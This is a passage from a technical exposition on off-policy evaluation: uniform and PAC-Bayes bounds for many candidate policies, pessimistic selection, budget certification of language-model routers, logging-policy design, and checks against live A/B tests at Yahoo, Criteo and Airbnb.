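The amount of logged data needed to compare $K$ candidate policies at a given precision and confidence level grows with the logarithm of $K$, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 requires no more additional data than going from one to 100. But $K$ must include every version the engineer tried on the log, even those she discarded early.

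### Infinite families and split logs

A router with an adjustable threshold has infinitely many versions, and dividing $\delta$ among them leaves nothing for each. But on a finite log, many thresholds give nearly the same weighted outcomes. Uniform bounds therefore use a *growth function* $M(n)$, which measures how many distinguishable sets of results the family can produce on a log of length $n$. Bottou and colleagues use a uniform version of the empirical Bernstein bound that replaces $2/\delta$ with $M(n)/\delta$. It also has larger constants, which rise from 2 to 18 in the square-root term and from 7/3 to 15 in the last term.

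For many families $M(n)$ grows only polynomially, so the margin still shrinks to zero as the log grows, but the constants make it large on small logs. In the running example, the margin is at least 0.80 with 1,000 records, which is too wide to be useful, and at least 0.04 with 100,000.

Kuzborskij and colleagues suggest PAC-Bayes bounds as a less conservative alternative. These bounds apply to random mixtures of policies and include a penalty that grows as the chosen mixture departs from one that the analyst fixed in advance. If the fixed mixture gives 100 policies equal weight, the penalty is $\ln 100$ for choosing a single policy, as in the union bound, and $\ln 2$ for choosing an even mixture of 50 of them.

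Splitting the log avoids these corrections. The analyst chooses a policy on one part and computes an ordinary interval for it on the other. That interval is valid no matter how many candidates she compared or how she chose among them. With half of the running example's log left for evaluation, the empirical Bernstein limit for an estimate of 0.70 is 0.46, which is slightly higher than the union bound's limit for 100 candidates and lower than its limit for ten. Splitting also leaves only half of the log to guide the choice, so she is more likely to pick an inferior policy.

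Splitting the log can fail when the evaluation relies on an outcome model. Suppose the outcome model overestimates the quality of the small model's answers to long requests. The search then favours routers that send long requests to the small model, and a similar outcome model fitted to the second half of the log overestimates those answers too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that this bias persists after splitting, whereas reweighting the second half avoids it. Splitting only the outcome model's data, while still using the whole log to choose the policy, isn't enough either. In the benchmark from *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, this sometimes made the estimate even more optimistic.

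A newer approach uses the whole log to build an interval specifically for the winner. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) describes a two-step version for a finite list of candidates. The first step bounds the unknown quantities that determine which candidate wins, and the second accounts for them in the interval. The method handles ties and correlated estimates.

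### Choosing the highest lower limit

The policy with the highest estimate can be a poor choice even if its confidence interval is valid. Bottou and colleagues warn that the log may have barely explored that policy. They recommend choosing the policy whose interval has the highest lower limit instead.

This rule has a simple guarantee. Let $L(\pi)$ be the lower limit for policy $\pi$, and suppose that all the limits hold. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is worth at least $L(\hat\pi)$, which is at least $L(\pi^*)$ because the rule picked the highest limit. Therefore

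$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*).$$

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) derives a bound on the loss from choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence limit. The bound depends only on how well the log measures the best policy. According to *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (2023), the estimate needs to be precise only for some good policy, even if the log covers the others poorly. If the best of 100 candidates has a true value of 0.70 and a lower limit of 0.58, the rule loses at most 0.12.

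In 2021, Kuzborskij and colleagues compared this rule with choosing by the estimate alone. The three candidates were a nearly ideal policy and two that the researchers had trained by maximizing importance-weighted estimates, which made the test hard for choosing by the estimate alone. On eight classification datasets, choosing by their Efron–Stein limit gave average success rates of 0.90 or 0.91, while choosing by a doubly robust estimate gave averages between 0.21 and 0.91.

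The limits must also be reliable. Empirical likelihood limits can fail too often at small error rates, and choosing policies by them gave success rates between 0.21 and 0.71 on the same datasets. In Sakhi and colleagues' 2024 tests, choosing by the logarithmic smoothing limit never produced a poor policy and found the best one more often than choosing by looser limits.

### Tuning Bing's ad auctions

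Bottou and colleagues applied this principle to two settings of Bing's ad auction. The first, the *squashing exponent* $\alpha$, raises the predicted click rate to a power in the score that ranks the ads:

$$\text{score}=\text{bid}\times(\text{predicted click rate})^{\alpha}.$$

An exponent below 1 makes the ranking depend less on predictions that may be wrong. Suppose one advertiser bids \$1 for an ad with a predicted click rate of 4%, and another bids \$3 for an ad with a predicted rate of 1%. With $\alpha=1$ the first ad ranks higher, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the second does. Changing the exponent also changes the scale of the scores, so the engineers had to adjust the second setting, the reserves, at the same time.

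They randomized both settings and logged 12 million pages over four weeks. They used this log to estimate bounds on the results of any combination of the two, separately for each group of similar queries. They then looked for settings that maximized the estimated value of clicks to advertisers, subject to a limit on the average number of ads above the search results. They didn't maximize Bing's own revenue because that might simply have raised prices. The limit protected users from seeing too many ads.

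Reweighting uses the clicks of real users. The alternative was to rerun the auctions with different settings and simulate users' clicks with a click model. Choosing the exponent that way would be circular, because the exponent is meant to compensate for errors in the click model. The paper demonstrates the method, but its published chart covers one group of queries and it gives no live results for the chosen settings, so it doesn't establish the size of any gain.

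### The objection that the rule is too conservative

Policies similar to the logging policy have small weights and narrow intervals, so the rule favours them. Suppose a router picks B with probability 0.001 and A otherwise, and a log of 1,000 requests contains no B record. The lower limit is about 0.57 for always choosing A and about 0.285 for splitting requests evenly between A and B. The rule selects always choosing A, although the true value of that policy is 0.60 and the true value of the even split is 0.70.

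Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, find the same tendency when the goal is a statistically significant improvement. The estimated improvement is the average of $y(w-1)$, so a record with a weight of 1 adds no noise. The policy most likely to show a significant improvement therefore keeps its changes to the logging probabilities small, especially where outcomes are noisy. Raising the expected improvement above that policy's level lowers the chance that the improvement will be significant.

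In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove that choosing the action with the highest lower confidence limit, the highest estimate or the highest upper confidence limit gives nearly the same worst-case loss. If the log contains many records of the bad actions and few of the good ones, the upper-limit rule finds a good action and the lower-limit rule doesn't. They also prove that no rule is close to the best possible on every problem.

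Their reply is that the lower-limit rule needs less from the log. It does well if the log contains plenty of data on at least one good action, whereas the upper-limit rule needs plenty of data on all the bad ones. Suppose the log covers a random $m$ of $k$ actions well and has one record of each of the others. The loss guaranteed by the lower-limit rule is then smaller than the upper-limit rule's with probability at least

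$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!},$$

which is 99.6% for five of ten actions. In their simulations too, the lower-limit rule was the best of the three on most problems once there were more than a few actions.

Real logs are usually more favourable than random ones. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) points out that companies have often already optimized their logging policies, so good items appear frequently and have narrow confidence intervals. The rule is therefore a sensible default for a company that will deploy the winner without another test. It is poorly suited to discovering that the current system rarely takes the best action. For that, Bottou and colleagues use the upper limits, which show which settings might be better but need more exploration.

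### Returning no new policy

A company may want a stronger guarantee that it will rarely replace its system with a worse one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a procedure that takes as inputs a minimum acceptable value, such as the current policy's value, and an error rate $\delta$.

1. Set aside four fifths of the log for a single test.
2. Search the other fifth for the policy with the highest estimated value among those likely to pass the test. This means predicting what the lower limit will be on the larger part of the log.
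3. Compute that one policy's lower limit on the test data. If it reaches the minimum, return the policy. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

With only one test, the procedure returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$, however many policies the search considered. Testing two policies on the same data and returning either one that passed could raise this error rate to $2\delta$. A failed test means that the evidence is insufficient, and the policy may still be better than the present one.

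When the log is small, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the first fifth and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by searching only mixtures of a new policy with the present one,

$$\alpha\,\pi(a\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid x).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the present policy gives an action a probability of 0.4, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. The procedure chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the search data and checking on the rest. The restriction is meant to favour policies near the logging policy, because those are the ones a small log can evaluate reliably.

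In the 2015 simulations of the mountain car problem, the version with guaranteed limits found an improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 when it used mixtures. The version with bootstrap limits, which have no guarantee, needed as few as 50. The researchers also repeated the procedure, using each accepted policy to collect more data. Fewer than 0.6% of the tests in the mountain car problem wrongly accepted a policy, when 5% was permitted, and none did in the other two problems. But the 5% rate applies to each proposal, so the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

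### Certifying that bad outcomes are rare

A company may care less about the average than about the worst cases, and require, for example, that at most 1% of requests cost more than some budget. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, ask how long a log must be to certify that a policy chosen with the same log meets such a requirement.

Let $u$ be the permitted share of requests over budget, $W$ the largest importance weight, $K$ the number of candidates and $\delta$ the permitted chance of certifying an unsafe policy. The safety margin $\gamma$ is the distance between $u$ and a safe policy's true share. The required number of records is proportional to

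$$\frac{W\,u\,\ln(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}.$$

Doubling the largest importance weight doubles the required log size, because the relevant actions appear half as often. Halving the safety margin quadruples the required size. With $\delta=5\%$, going from 32 candidate policies to 1,024 increases it by only 54%.

An upper limit from the empirical Bernstein bound, with a union bound over the candidates, achieves this rate. No method can do better by more than a constant factor, but the proof covers only a simple family of problems in which each candidate always takes its own rarely logged action. Searching among candidates that share actions can require fewer records. Exact duplicates should require no extra records, although the union bound counts them as separate candidates. In a simulation of routers sharing five actions, going from 2 candidates to 125 raised the required log from 15,000 records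 to 27,000.

Without the correction for $K$, the risk of certifying a router that violates the budget requirement grows with the number of candidates. In a stress test, Bourigault and Bourigault used routers whose costs exceeded the budget slightly too often. At a nominal error rate of 5%, an uncorrected test certified one of them in 26% of logs with 32 routers, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. The corrected methods made this error in at most 0.8% of logs.

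### What a reduced log loses

To save space, a company might replace each record with one number per candidate policy, the *weighted within-budget indicator*, which equals the importance weight if the request stayed within budget and zero if it didn't. Averaging a candidate's numbers gives an unbiased estimate of the share of requests that would stay within budget under that policy, but the company can no longer tell from a zero which action failed.

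Suppose a router picks each of two actions half the time, and one candidate always takes action 1 while the other always takes action 2. If we keep only the two candidates' importance-weighted rewards for each request, a success with action 1 is recorded as (2, 0), a success with action 2 as (0, 2), and any failure as (0, 0). For a log with one success for each action and two failures, these records are the same whether both failures came from action 1 or both came from action 2.

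With the full log, an analyst can compare a few failures directly. With the reduced log, she has to detect a small difference between two large numbers of successes. Bourigault and Bourigault prove that in the simple family every method that uses only the reduced records needs a log proportional to

$$\frac{W\,(1-u)\,\ln(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}.$$

Ignoring constants, this is larger by a factor of $(1-u)/u$, which is 19 when the policy may exceed the budget on 5% of requests and 99 when it may do so on 1%. For a similar reason, weighting failures instead of successes made the plain estimate more precise in the running example.

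Two totals for each candidate repair the loss: the sum of its weights and the sum of its squared weights, over all records. Subtracting the within-budget sums from these totals leaves the sums for the requests that went over budget:

$$\sum_{\text{over}}w_i=\sum_{\text{all}}w_i-\sum_{\text{within}}w_i,\qquad \sum_{\text{over}}w_i^2=\sum_{\text{all}}w_i^2-\sum_{\text{within}}w_i^2.$$

The results give the average and variance used in the empirical Bernstein bound, so the analyst gets exactly the same limit as from the full log.

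They tested the repair on RouterBench, a dataset with the quality and cost of five language models' answers to 36,481 prompts. They simulated logs in which each model was picked equally often, and compared 32 routers under a rule that at most 5% of requests could exceed the budget.

| | With the two totals | Within-budget bound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed to certify a router in 90% of logs | 1,900 | 26,700 |
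| Logs of 3,640 records that certified a router | 100% | 0.3% |
| Average quality of the deployed router | 0.607 | 0.305 |

When no router passed, the procedure defaulted to sending every request to the cheap model Mistral-7B, which has a quality of 0.305. The best router that met the budget had a quality of 0.614, so the repair recovered nearly all the possible gain without new data. The most accurate router had a quality of 0.779 but would have exceeded the budget on about 91% of requests.

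Methods that already use the sum of the weights did as well as the repaired bound, so the problem affects only companies that discard that sum. The study doesn't measure how common this is. On RouterBench, splitting the log required 6.6 to 11 times as many records as a comparable method that used the whole log, because the router selected on the first half was often barely within the budget and therefore hard to certify.

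In a separate test, the researchers used one log of 9,800 mathematics problems to certify a router under a rule that at most 10% of answers could be longer than 2,161 tokens. The upper limit on the share of overlong answers was 9.7%, and 5.1% of the fresh answers to 2,000 new problems were too long. This kind of certificate limits how often a request exceeds the token budget, but not by how much.

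## Designing the log and checking estimates against live tests

A company can prevent many of the problems described in earlier sections by deciding, before it collects any data, what its system will record and how much it will randomize. Later, it can learn how far to trust its estimates by comparing them with the results of live tests.

### What each record must hold

The table shows one record from the router.

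| Field | Example | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Hard request, 820 words | Both policies' probabilities depend on it |
| Eligible actions | Small model, large model | The options can change from hour to hour |
| Chosen action | Large model | The importance weight refers to this action |
| Propensity | 0.9 | It is the denominator of the weight |
| Outcome | Helpful, marked within 24 hours | It is the quantity to average |
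| Policy version | Router 14 | An engineer can use it to recompute any probability |

When the system makes a decision, it should immediately log every field except the outcome. An analyst who reconstructs the context later may include facts that the router didn't have, such as a user history that now contains the logged request.

The log should store which actions were eligible at each decision, a detail that is easy to overlook. Suppose the large model is down for an hour, so the small model answers every request with probability 1. An analyst who assumes the usual propensity of 0.1 for hard requests will give the hard requests from that hour ten times the correct weight. The records in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, from the advertising company Criteo, include the set of eligible products along with the displayed ranking and its probability.

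The analyst needs a rule for which logged records get credit for an outcome. Someone planning a trip may see the same listing in several searches before booking it. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) credits a booking to every search in the experiment that showed the listing. One booking then affects several records, so they are no longer independent. A user identifier lets the analyst group them.

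### The best logging policy for one known target

Suppose the company knows which policy it wants to evaluate. In one context, the logging policy affects the variance of the plain estimate only through the sum

$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2\,m(x,a)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)},\qquad m(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[y^2\mid x,a].$$

Moving a little probability from one action to another lowers this sum whenever $\pi^2m/\pi_0^2$ is larger for the action that gains. At the minimum, this ratio must be the same for every action, which gives

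$$\pi_0^*(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{m(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid x)\sqrt{m(x,a')}}.$$

The best logging policy picks each action with probability proportional to the target policy's probability times $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the action's mean squared outcome. Douglas and colleagues prove this for outcomes of 0 or 1, in which case $m$ is the action's success rate.

In the running example, the products are 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.387 and 0.5 × √0.8 = 0.447, so the best logging policy sends 46% of requests to A and 54% to B. With 1,000 requests, the standard error falls from 0.041 to 0.0144. Running the target policy itself would give 0.0145.

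The best logging policy has a larger advantage over running the target policy when the actions' success rates differ more. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the target policy picks the better action only 10% of the time. The best logging policy picks it 25% of the time. This makes the variance about 24% lower than in a live run of the target policy, and 30% of users get a good outcome instead of 18%. Douglas and colleagues prove that the best logging policy never gives higher variance or fewer good outcomes than the target policy.

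They conclude that a company should collect data this way instead of running the target policy live. That advice assumes known success rates, and the only evidence for it beyond the proofs comes from simulations. A live run also exposes faults in the new software. If the target policy always makes the same choice in a given context, the best logging policy is the target policy itself.

The best logging policy also depends on the estimator. Douglas and colleagues argue that probability should go to actions with high average outcomes, not noisy ones. This is right for the plain estimate, but a doubly robust estimate with a perfect outcome model leaves only the outcome noise, so the best logging policy picks actions in proportion to $\pi(a\mid x)\,\sigma(x,a)$. In the running example, A is the noisier action, and the best split becomes 55% A and 45% B.

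### Unknown targets and uncertain outcomes

A company often starts logging before it has built the policies it will want to evaluate. If it knows nothing about the targets or the outcomes, choosing uniformly at random minimizes the largest possible error. If it knows the success rates $r(x,a)$ but not the targets, the corresponding choice is

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)=\frac{r(x,a)}{c+r(x,a)^2},$$

with $c$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. For success rates of 60% and 80%, this gives 48% A and 52% B. The standard error with 1,000 requests is then at most 0.030, whichever target policy the company later chooses.

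Douglas and colleagues handle a list of likely targets by replacing $\pi(a\mid x)$ in the formula for the best log with the root mean square of the targets' probabilities. Suppose the company is equally likely to evaluate "always A" and the even split. The root mean squares are 0.79 for A and 0.35 for B, and the best log sends 66% of requests to A, whereas averaging the two targets would send 72%. The root mean square sends more requests to B than averaging does because the variance of a target's estimate grows with the square of the probability it gives an action, so an action that only one target uses still matters a lot.

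Success rates usually come from a model, and its errors can make the log worse than no design at all. If the model badly underestimates an action, the system rarely picks it and its few records get large weights. Douglas and colleagues therefore pull each prediction $\hat r$ towards the average prediction $\bar r(x)$ for that context:

$$\tilde r(x,a)=(1-\kappa)\,\hat r(x,a)+\kappa\,\bar r(x),\qquad \kappa=1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat r,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}.$$

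The analyst computes $\kappa$ from older records that the model was not trained on. If the predictions are pure noise, their covariance with outcomes is zero, so $\kappa$ is 1 and the log follows the target policy. With $\kappa=0.5$, predictions of 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.2 and 0.4. In simulations, the adjusted design had a lower error than running the target policy at every noise level the researchers tried.

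The formula for $\kappa$, however, uses the variation across all records, but the adjustment should depend on how much actions differ within one context. If users differ much more than actions do, $\kappa$ will be too small and the log will rely too heavily on the predictions.

### Limiting the cost of exploration

Exploration can be expensive, for instance when B is the large model and costs more per request. The first increases in exploration bring most of the benefit. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 requests in the running example.

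| Share of requests sent to B | Plain estimate | Self-normalized estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| 20% | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 30% | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 54% | 0.014 | 0.015 |

A better estimator can partly replace exploration. Self-normalization with 20% of requests at B is more precise here than the plain estimate with 30%.

In a large catalogue, uniform exploration wastes most of the log and shows users many items they don't want. Douglas and colleagues simulated a target policy that picks among the 10 best of 10,000 items. A log of 1,000 records that concentrated on the 10 items with the highest predicted success rates gave estimates as accurate as those from a uniform log of 100,000 records.

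They also compared simple rules that an engineer could deploy without solving for the best log. In a simulation with 100,000 items, 1,000 records and a target policy spread over 200 items, picking evenly among the top $k$ items worked best at $k=181$, with a typical error of 0.006. Picking items in proportion to a power of the predicted success rate did nearly as well, at 0.007. The softmax rule, which uses an exponential function of the prediction, had a typical error of 0.044. The researchers suggest setting $k$ close to the number of items the target policy uses.

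A top-$k$ log violates overlap for the items it leaves out. Douglas and colleagues give a condition under which logging an action is better than leaving it out. If a context accounts for a share $p(x)$ of the $n$ requests, it is enough that

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)>\frac{1}{r(x,a)\,(n\,p(x)+1)}.$$

The log should contain at least about one success with that action in that context. For an item with a 5% success rate in a context with 1,000 requests, the threshold is a 2% probability of choosing the item. The condition is only a rough guide because the proof keeps the probabilities of the other actions fixed, whereas raising one action's probability must lower that of others.

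### Dividing a budget among existing policies

Engineers cannot always design a new logging policy, but they may have several existing ones to collect data with. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, study how to spend a fixed budget when each record from policy $k$ costs $c_k$. They combine the records as if a single mixed policy had produced them. If policy $\pi_k$ supplied $n_k$ of the $n$ records, the weight is

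$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\sum_k (n_k/n)\,\pi_k(a\mid x)}.$$

Suppose one router picks B 10% of the time, another picks it half the time, and each handles 500 requests. To evaluate a policy that picks B half the time, using each router's own propensities gives B records a weight of 5 from the first router and 1 from the second, with a standard error of 0.031. Pooling the logs gives B an average propensity of 0.3 and a weight of 1.67 in both, and the standard error falls to 0.019. With pooling, only the combined log needs overlap, so a router that always picks A and another that always picks B can together provide a usable log.

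To compute these weights, the analyst needs every router's probability for every logged action, including actions a different router chose. That is a strong reason to record the policy version and keep old versions runnable.

Pooling also requires all the policies to face the same users and conditions. If the first router ran in June and the second in July, when users were harder to satisfy, most B records would come from July and B would look worse than it is. Weighting each record by the propensity of the router that logged it would still correctly estimate the target policy's average value over the two months.

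To decide which policy to use for the next record, Biswas and Zhu estimate how much one more record from each would reduce the variance per unit of cost. For a single target policy, this gain is roughly

$$\frac{1}{c_k}\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2\,\sigma^2(x,a)\,\pi_k(a\mid x)}{\big(\sum_j n_j\,\pi_j(a\mid x)\big)^2},$$

plus a term for the differences between contexts. A policy is worth paying for if it often takes actions that are important to the target policy, noisy and still rare in the log. With several targets, the method gives priority to those it currently estimates least precisely.

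The cheapest policy is not always the best choice. In one simulation with five policies, a nearly uniform policy cost 16 per record, and the best division of the budget didn't use it. In another simulation, the nearly uniform policy cost 2 per record and supplied 74% of the records, even though a different policy cost 1.

In three simulated settings with a budget of 24,000, the method's largest error was within about 2% of the error from a plan based on the true outcome variances. It was 15% to 21% lower than with equal spending on each policy, and 42% to 51% lower than with the cheapest policy alone. In two of these settings, the 95% intervals for individual targets covered the true value 94.4% to 96.6% of the time. A simulation based on an HIV drug trial showed similar improvements in accuracy. The method doesn't need the total budget in advance, so a company can stop early and still have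 a well-balanced log.

### What agreement with a live test means

Studies of real systems use several measures of agreement between estimates and live tests, and an estimator can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose three new rankers raise the click rate by 1%, 2% and 3%, and the estimates from the log are 11%, 12% and 13%. The correlation is perfect and the rankers are in the right order, but every estimate is 10 percentage points too high, and narrow intervals around the estimates would miss the true values. If the intervals instead ran from −20% to 25% for all three rankers, they would contain the true values but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rankers.

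Noise in live tests also limits how well their measured effects can correlate with off-policy estimates. If half the variance in the measured effects is noise, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with them.

### Yahoo's front page

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) reports an early check. Yahoo's front page highlighted one news story from a pool of about 20, which editors refreshed every hour. For a small share of visitors, the system picked the story uniformly at random. To evaluate another policy, the researchers kept only the records in which that policy would have picked the story shown, about one in 20, and averaged the clicks. This method, which they call replay, gives the same result as self-normalized reweighting because every record kept has the same weight.

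The first comparison covered ten days in November 2009 and about 40 million random events. The target policy, which was also serving a separate group of visitors, showed everyone the story with the highest estimated click rate. The estimates in the charts are very close to the live click rates for individual stories and for each day, but the paper gives no error figures.

The offline estimates agreed with the live results only after the researchers counted consecutive views of one story by one visitor as a single view. Visitors in the live group often saw the same story several times in a row, while visitors in the random group usually saw a different story each time. People are less likely to click on a story they have already passed over, so the repeated views violated the isolation assumption.

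The second comparison involved three algorithms that learned from clicks as they ran. Unrecorded business rules sometimes forced the live system to show a particular story, so the estimates didn't match the live click rates directly. The researchers divided each algorithm's estimated click rate by its live rate and checked whether different algorithms had the same ratio on the same day. For two simple algorithms over 16 days in 2009, the line fitted to their daily ratios had a slope of 1.019. For a simple and a personalized algorithm over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113.

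They conclude that the log can be used to compare algorithms reliably even with these business rules. The second slope suggests more caution, because if the line passes through the origin, the estimated advantage of one algorithm over the other was off by about 11%, which is more than most improvements to a mature system.

A single pass through a log can also mislead when the policy learns. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that picks one of two actions at random at the start and keeps it forever. If one action always succeeds and the other always fails, the algorithm's expected success rate is 50%. But every run gives 0% or 100%, however long the log, so the analyst has to average over many runs.

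### Criteo's 39 A/B tests

The Criteo study checked reweighted estimates against 39 past A/B tests of product recommenders, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations in total. For each test, it used the control group's log to estimate how much the new recommender would change clicks, then compared the estimate with the measured change.

Plain reweighting was useless because the number of possible rankings made the weights enormous. In one test, keeping the variance acceptable required a cap on the weights below about 100, but guaranteeing a small enough bias required a cap above $10^{23}$. The researchers used a cap of 100 and tried four ways of dealing with the value that capping removes.

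| Estimator | Correlation with A/B tests | Share of predicted improvements that were real | Share of real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping only | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 28% | 64% |
| Capping, self-normalized | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 47% | 33% |
| Self-normalized within groups | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 53% | 28% |
| Corrected for each context | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 56% | 16% |

(The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of bootstrap samples.)

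Capping alone always underestimated the new recommender, which is the bias described earlier. Self-normalization assumes that the part removed by capping performs like the rest, and the paper gives an example where this fails. Suppose 10% of customers are registered and earn the company 10 per visit, while the others earn it 1. A new policy raises earnings from registered customers to 12 per visit, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, self-normalization estimates the new average at 1.8, below the old policy's 1.9.

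The last estimator avoids this by correcting within each context. It divides each capped weight $\bar w_i$ by the average capped weight expected in that context:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\bar w_i\,y_i}{\mathbb{E}[\bar w\mid x_i]}.$$

The analyst can approximate the denominator by sampling rankings from the target policy. In the example, this restores the estimate of 2.1.

The best estimator was useful as a filter in 2018, since it missed only about one in six real improvements. But almost half of the improvements it predicted were not real, so it could not replace the A/B tests. The correlations may also be slightly too high, because the researchers subtracted the same control-group average from both the estimated and the measured results. Random error in that average shifts both in the same direction.

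### Airbnb's online method

The Airbnb study from 2025 reports a correlation of 0.65 with A/B tests over 30 experiments. Its method, which it calls "counterfactual evaluation", runs both rankers on every live search, shows the user one of the two lists, and stores the other. It does not reweight old logs, so the company has to build the new ranker and show its results to real users.

When a user books a listing, the method compares its positions in the two lists. One of its measures gives the displayed ranker credit if it placed the booked listing more than two positions higher than the other ranker did. The credit is $1-0.9^{\,d-2}$, where $d$ is the difference in positions. If the listing was 3rd in the displayed list and 10th in the hidden one, the credit is $1-0.9^5$, or about 0.41. The analyst then compares the average credit for the two rankers.

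Zhang and colleagues chose an online method because estimates from old logs were too inaccurate to select candidates for A/B tests, and because the search system is so complex that propensities are hard to obtain. Their main measure needed about one fifteenth of an A/B test's traffic, and the position-based credit needed about one hundredth.

The method failed mainly when the rankers differed in how well they used a person's recent activity. Both rankers are given the same history, so the one that uses it better benefits from clicks on the other ranker's results. In an A/B test, those clicks would have to come from its own results.

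Airbnb also tested *interleaving*, which merges the two rankers' lists into one and counts which ranker's listings users book. Over 29 experiments, its correlation with A/B tests was 0.6, and the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time. Interleaving failed for a ranker that gave up some expected bookings to serve a second goal. In the merged list, users preferred the old ranker's more attractive listings, so the new ranker appeared to lose bookings, although the A/B test found no loss.

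With 30 experiments, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.38 to 0.82, so the study doesn't show that either online method predicts A/B results better than the other, or better than Criteo's best estimator did on a different system.

Both comparisons cover only rankers that went on to an A/B test unchanged or nearly unchanged. Companies rarely test candidates that did badly at an earlier stage, so such studies provide little evidence about good ideas that the earlier stage rejected. A company could check whether it is rejecting good ideas by running live tests on a few rejected candidates, chosen at random.

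### Other comparisons

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of check possible outside large companies by publishing logs from several policies that ran on the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. A researcher can use one policy's log to estimate another's value, then compare the estimate with the average outcome in the second policy's own log. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) made the same comparison using a six-week A/B test of four playlist-shuffling methods on a music-streaming service. Testing four policies can reveal large errors, but four are too few to measure the correlation between estimates and live results.

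Practitioners still use reweighting before live tests. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) used capped weights and seven days of logs from Spotify's home page to compare ways of mixing music and podcasts, then ran an online evaluation. Other offline measures can miss real improvements. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) compared a new Spotify playlist ranker with an older one. The two performed similarly on offline metrics computed on data like their training data, but in an A/B test with millions of users, the new one increased streams by 0.75% and reduced skips by 0.61%.

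### Choosing correctly with inaccurate values

An estimator with noisier value estimates can still be better for choosing between policies. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated 10,000 A/B tests of two recommenders. Comparing the two groups' averages picked the worse recommender in 27% of trials. Reweighting a log from one of the recommenders did so in 9%, although its estimates of the individual values varied more.

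Reweighting did better because both of its estimates came from the same records, so their errors tended to go in the same direction and partly cancelled in the difference. If two estimates each have a standard error of 0.04 and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a standard error of about 0.013. If two estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 0.015, their difference has a standard error of about 0.021.

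The simulation was designed to satisfy the conditions for reweighting, and the advantage of logs over live tests depends on the policies being similar, so this result does not show that logs are better in general. An analyst can also reweight the data from the A/B test itself, as described earlier.

### Interval coverage, the missing measurement

| System | Comparison | Correlation with live results | Correct choice or direction | Interval coverage |
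|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1 fixed policy, 3 learning algorithms | Not reported | Not reported | Not measured |
| Criteo | 39 A/B tests | 0.49 at best | 56% of predicted improvements were real | Not measured |
| Airbnb, online comparison | 30 A/B tests | 0.65 | Not reported | Not measured |
| Airbnb, interleaving | 29 A/B tests | 0.6 | 82% | Not measured |
| Simulated recommenders | 10,000 simulated tests | Not applicable | 91% | Not measured |

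The Bing experiment compared estimates with results from one live group, and Meta's production test measured the error in each method's value estimates and how often each method picked the best candidate. Neither these two tests nor the studies in the table show how often a 95% confidence interval computed from a log contains the result of a live test.

A company with an archive of A/B tests could measure this cheaply. For each test, the analyst uses the control group's log to estimate the new policy's value, with standard error $s_1$, and compares it with the new policy's average outcome in the test group, with standard error $s_2$. The two groups are separate, so if the normal approximation holds and the estimate is unbiased, the difference should be smaller than

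$$1.96\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

in about 95% of tests. The analyst has to include $s_2$ because the live result is also uncertain. She should also fix the estimator and the cap before looking at the test groups.

An archive as large as Criteo's would be enough to detect serious problems. In 39 independent tests, a sound procedure would miss about two, and five or more only about 4% of the time. If the company found ten misses, its intervals would be leaving out an important source of error, such as unrecorded business rules or a change in the users.
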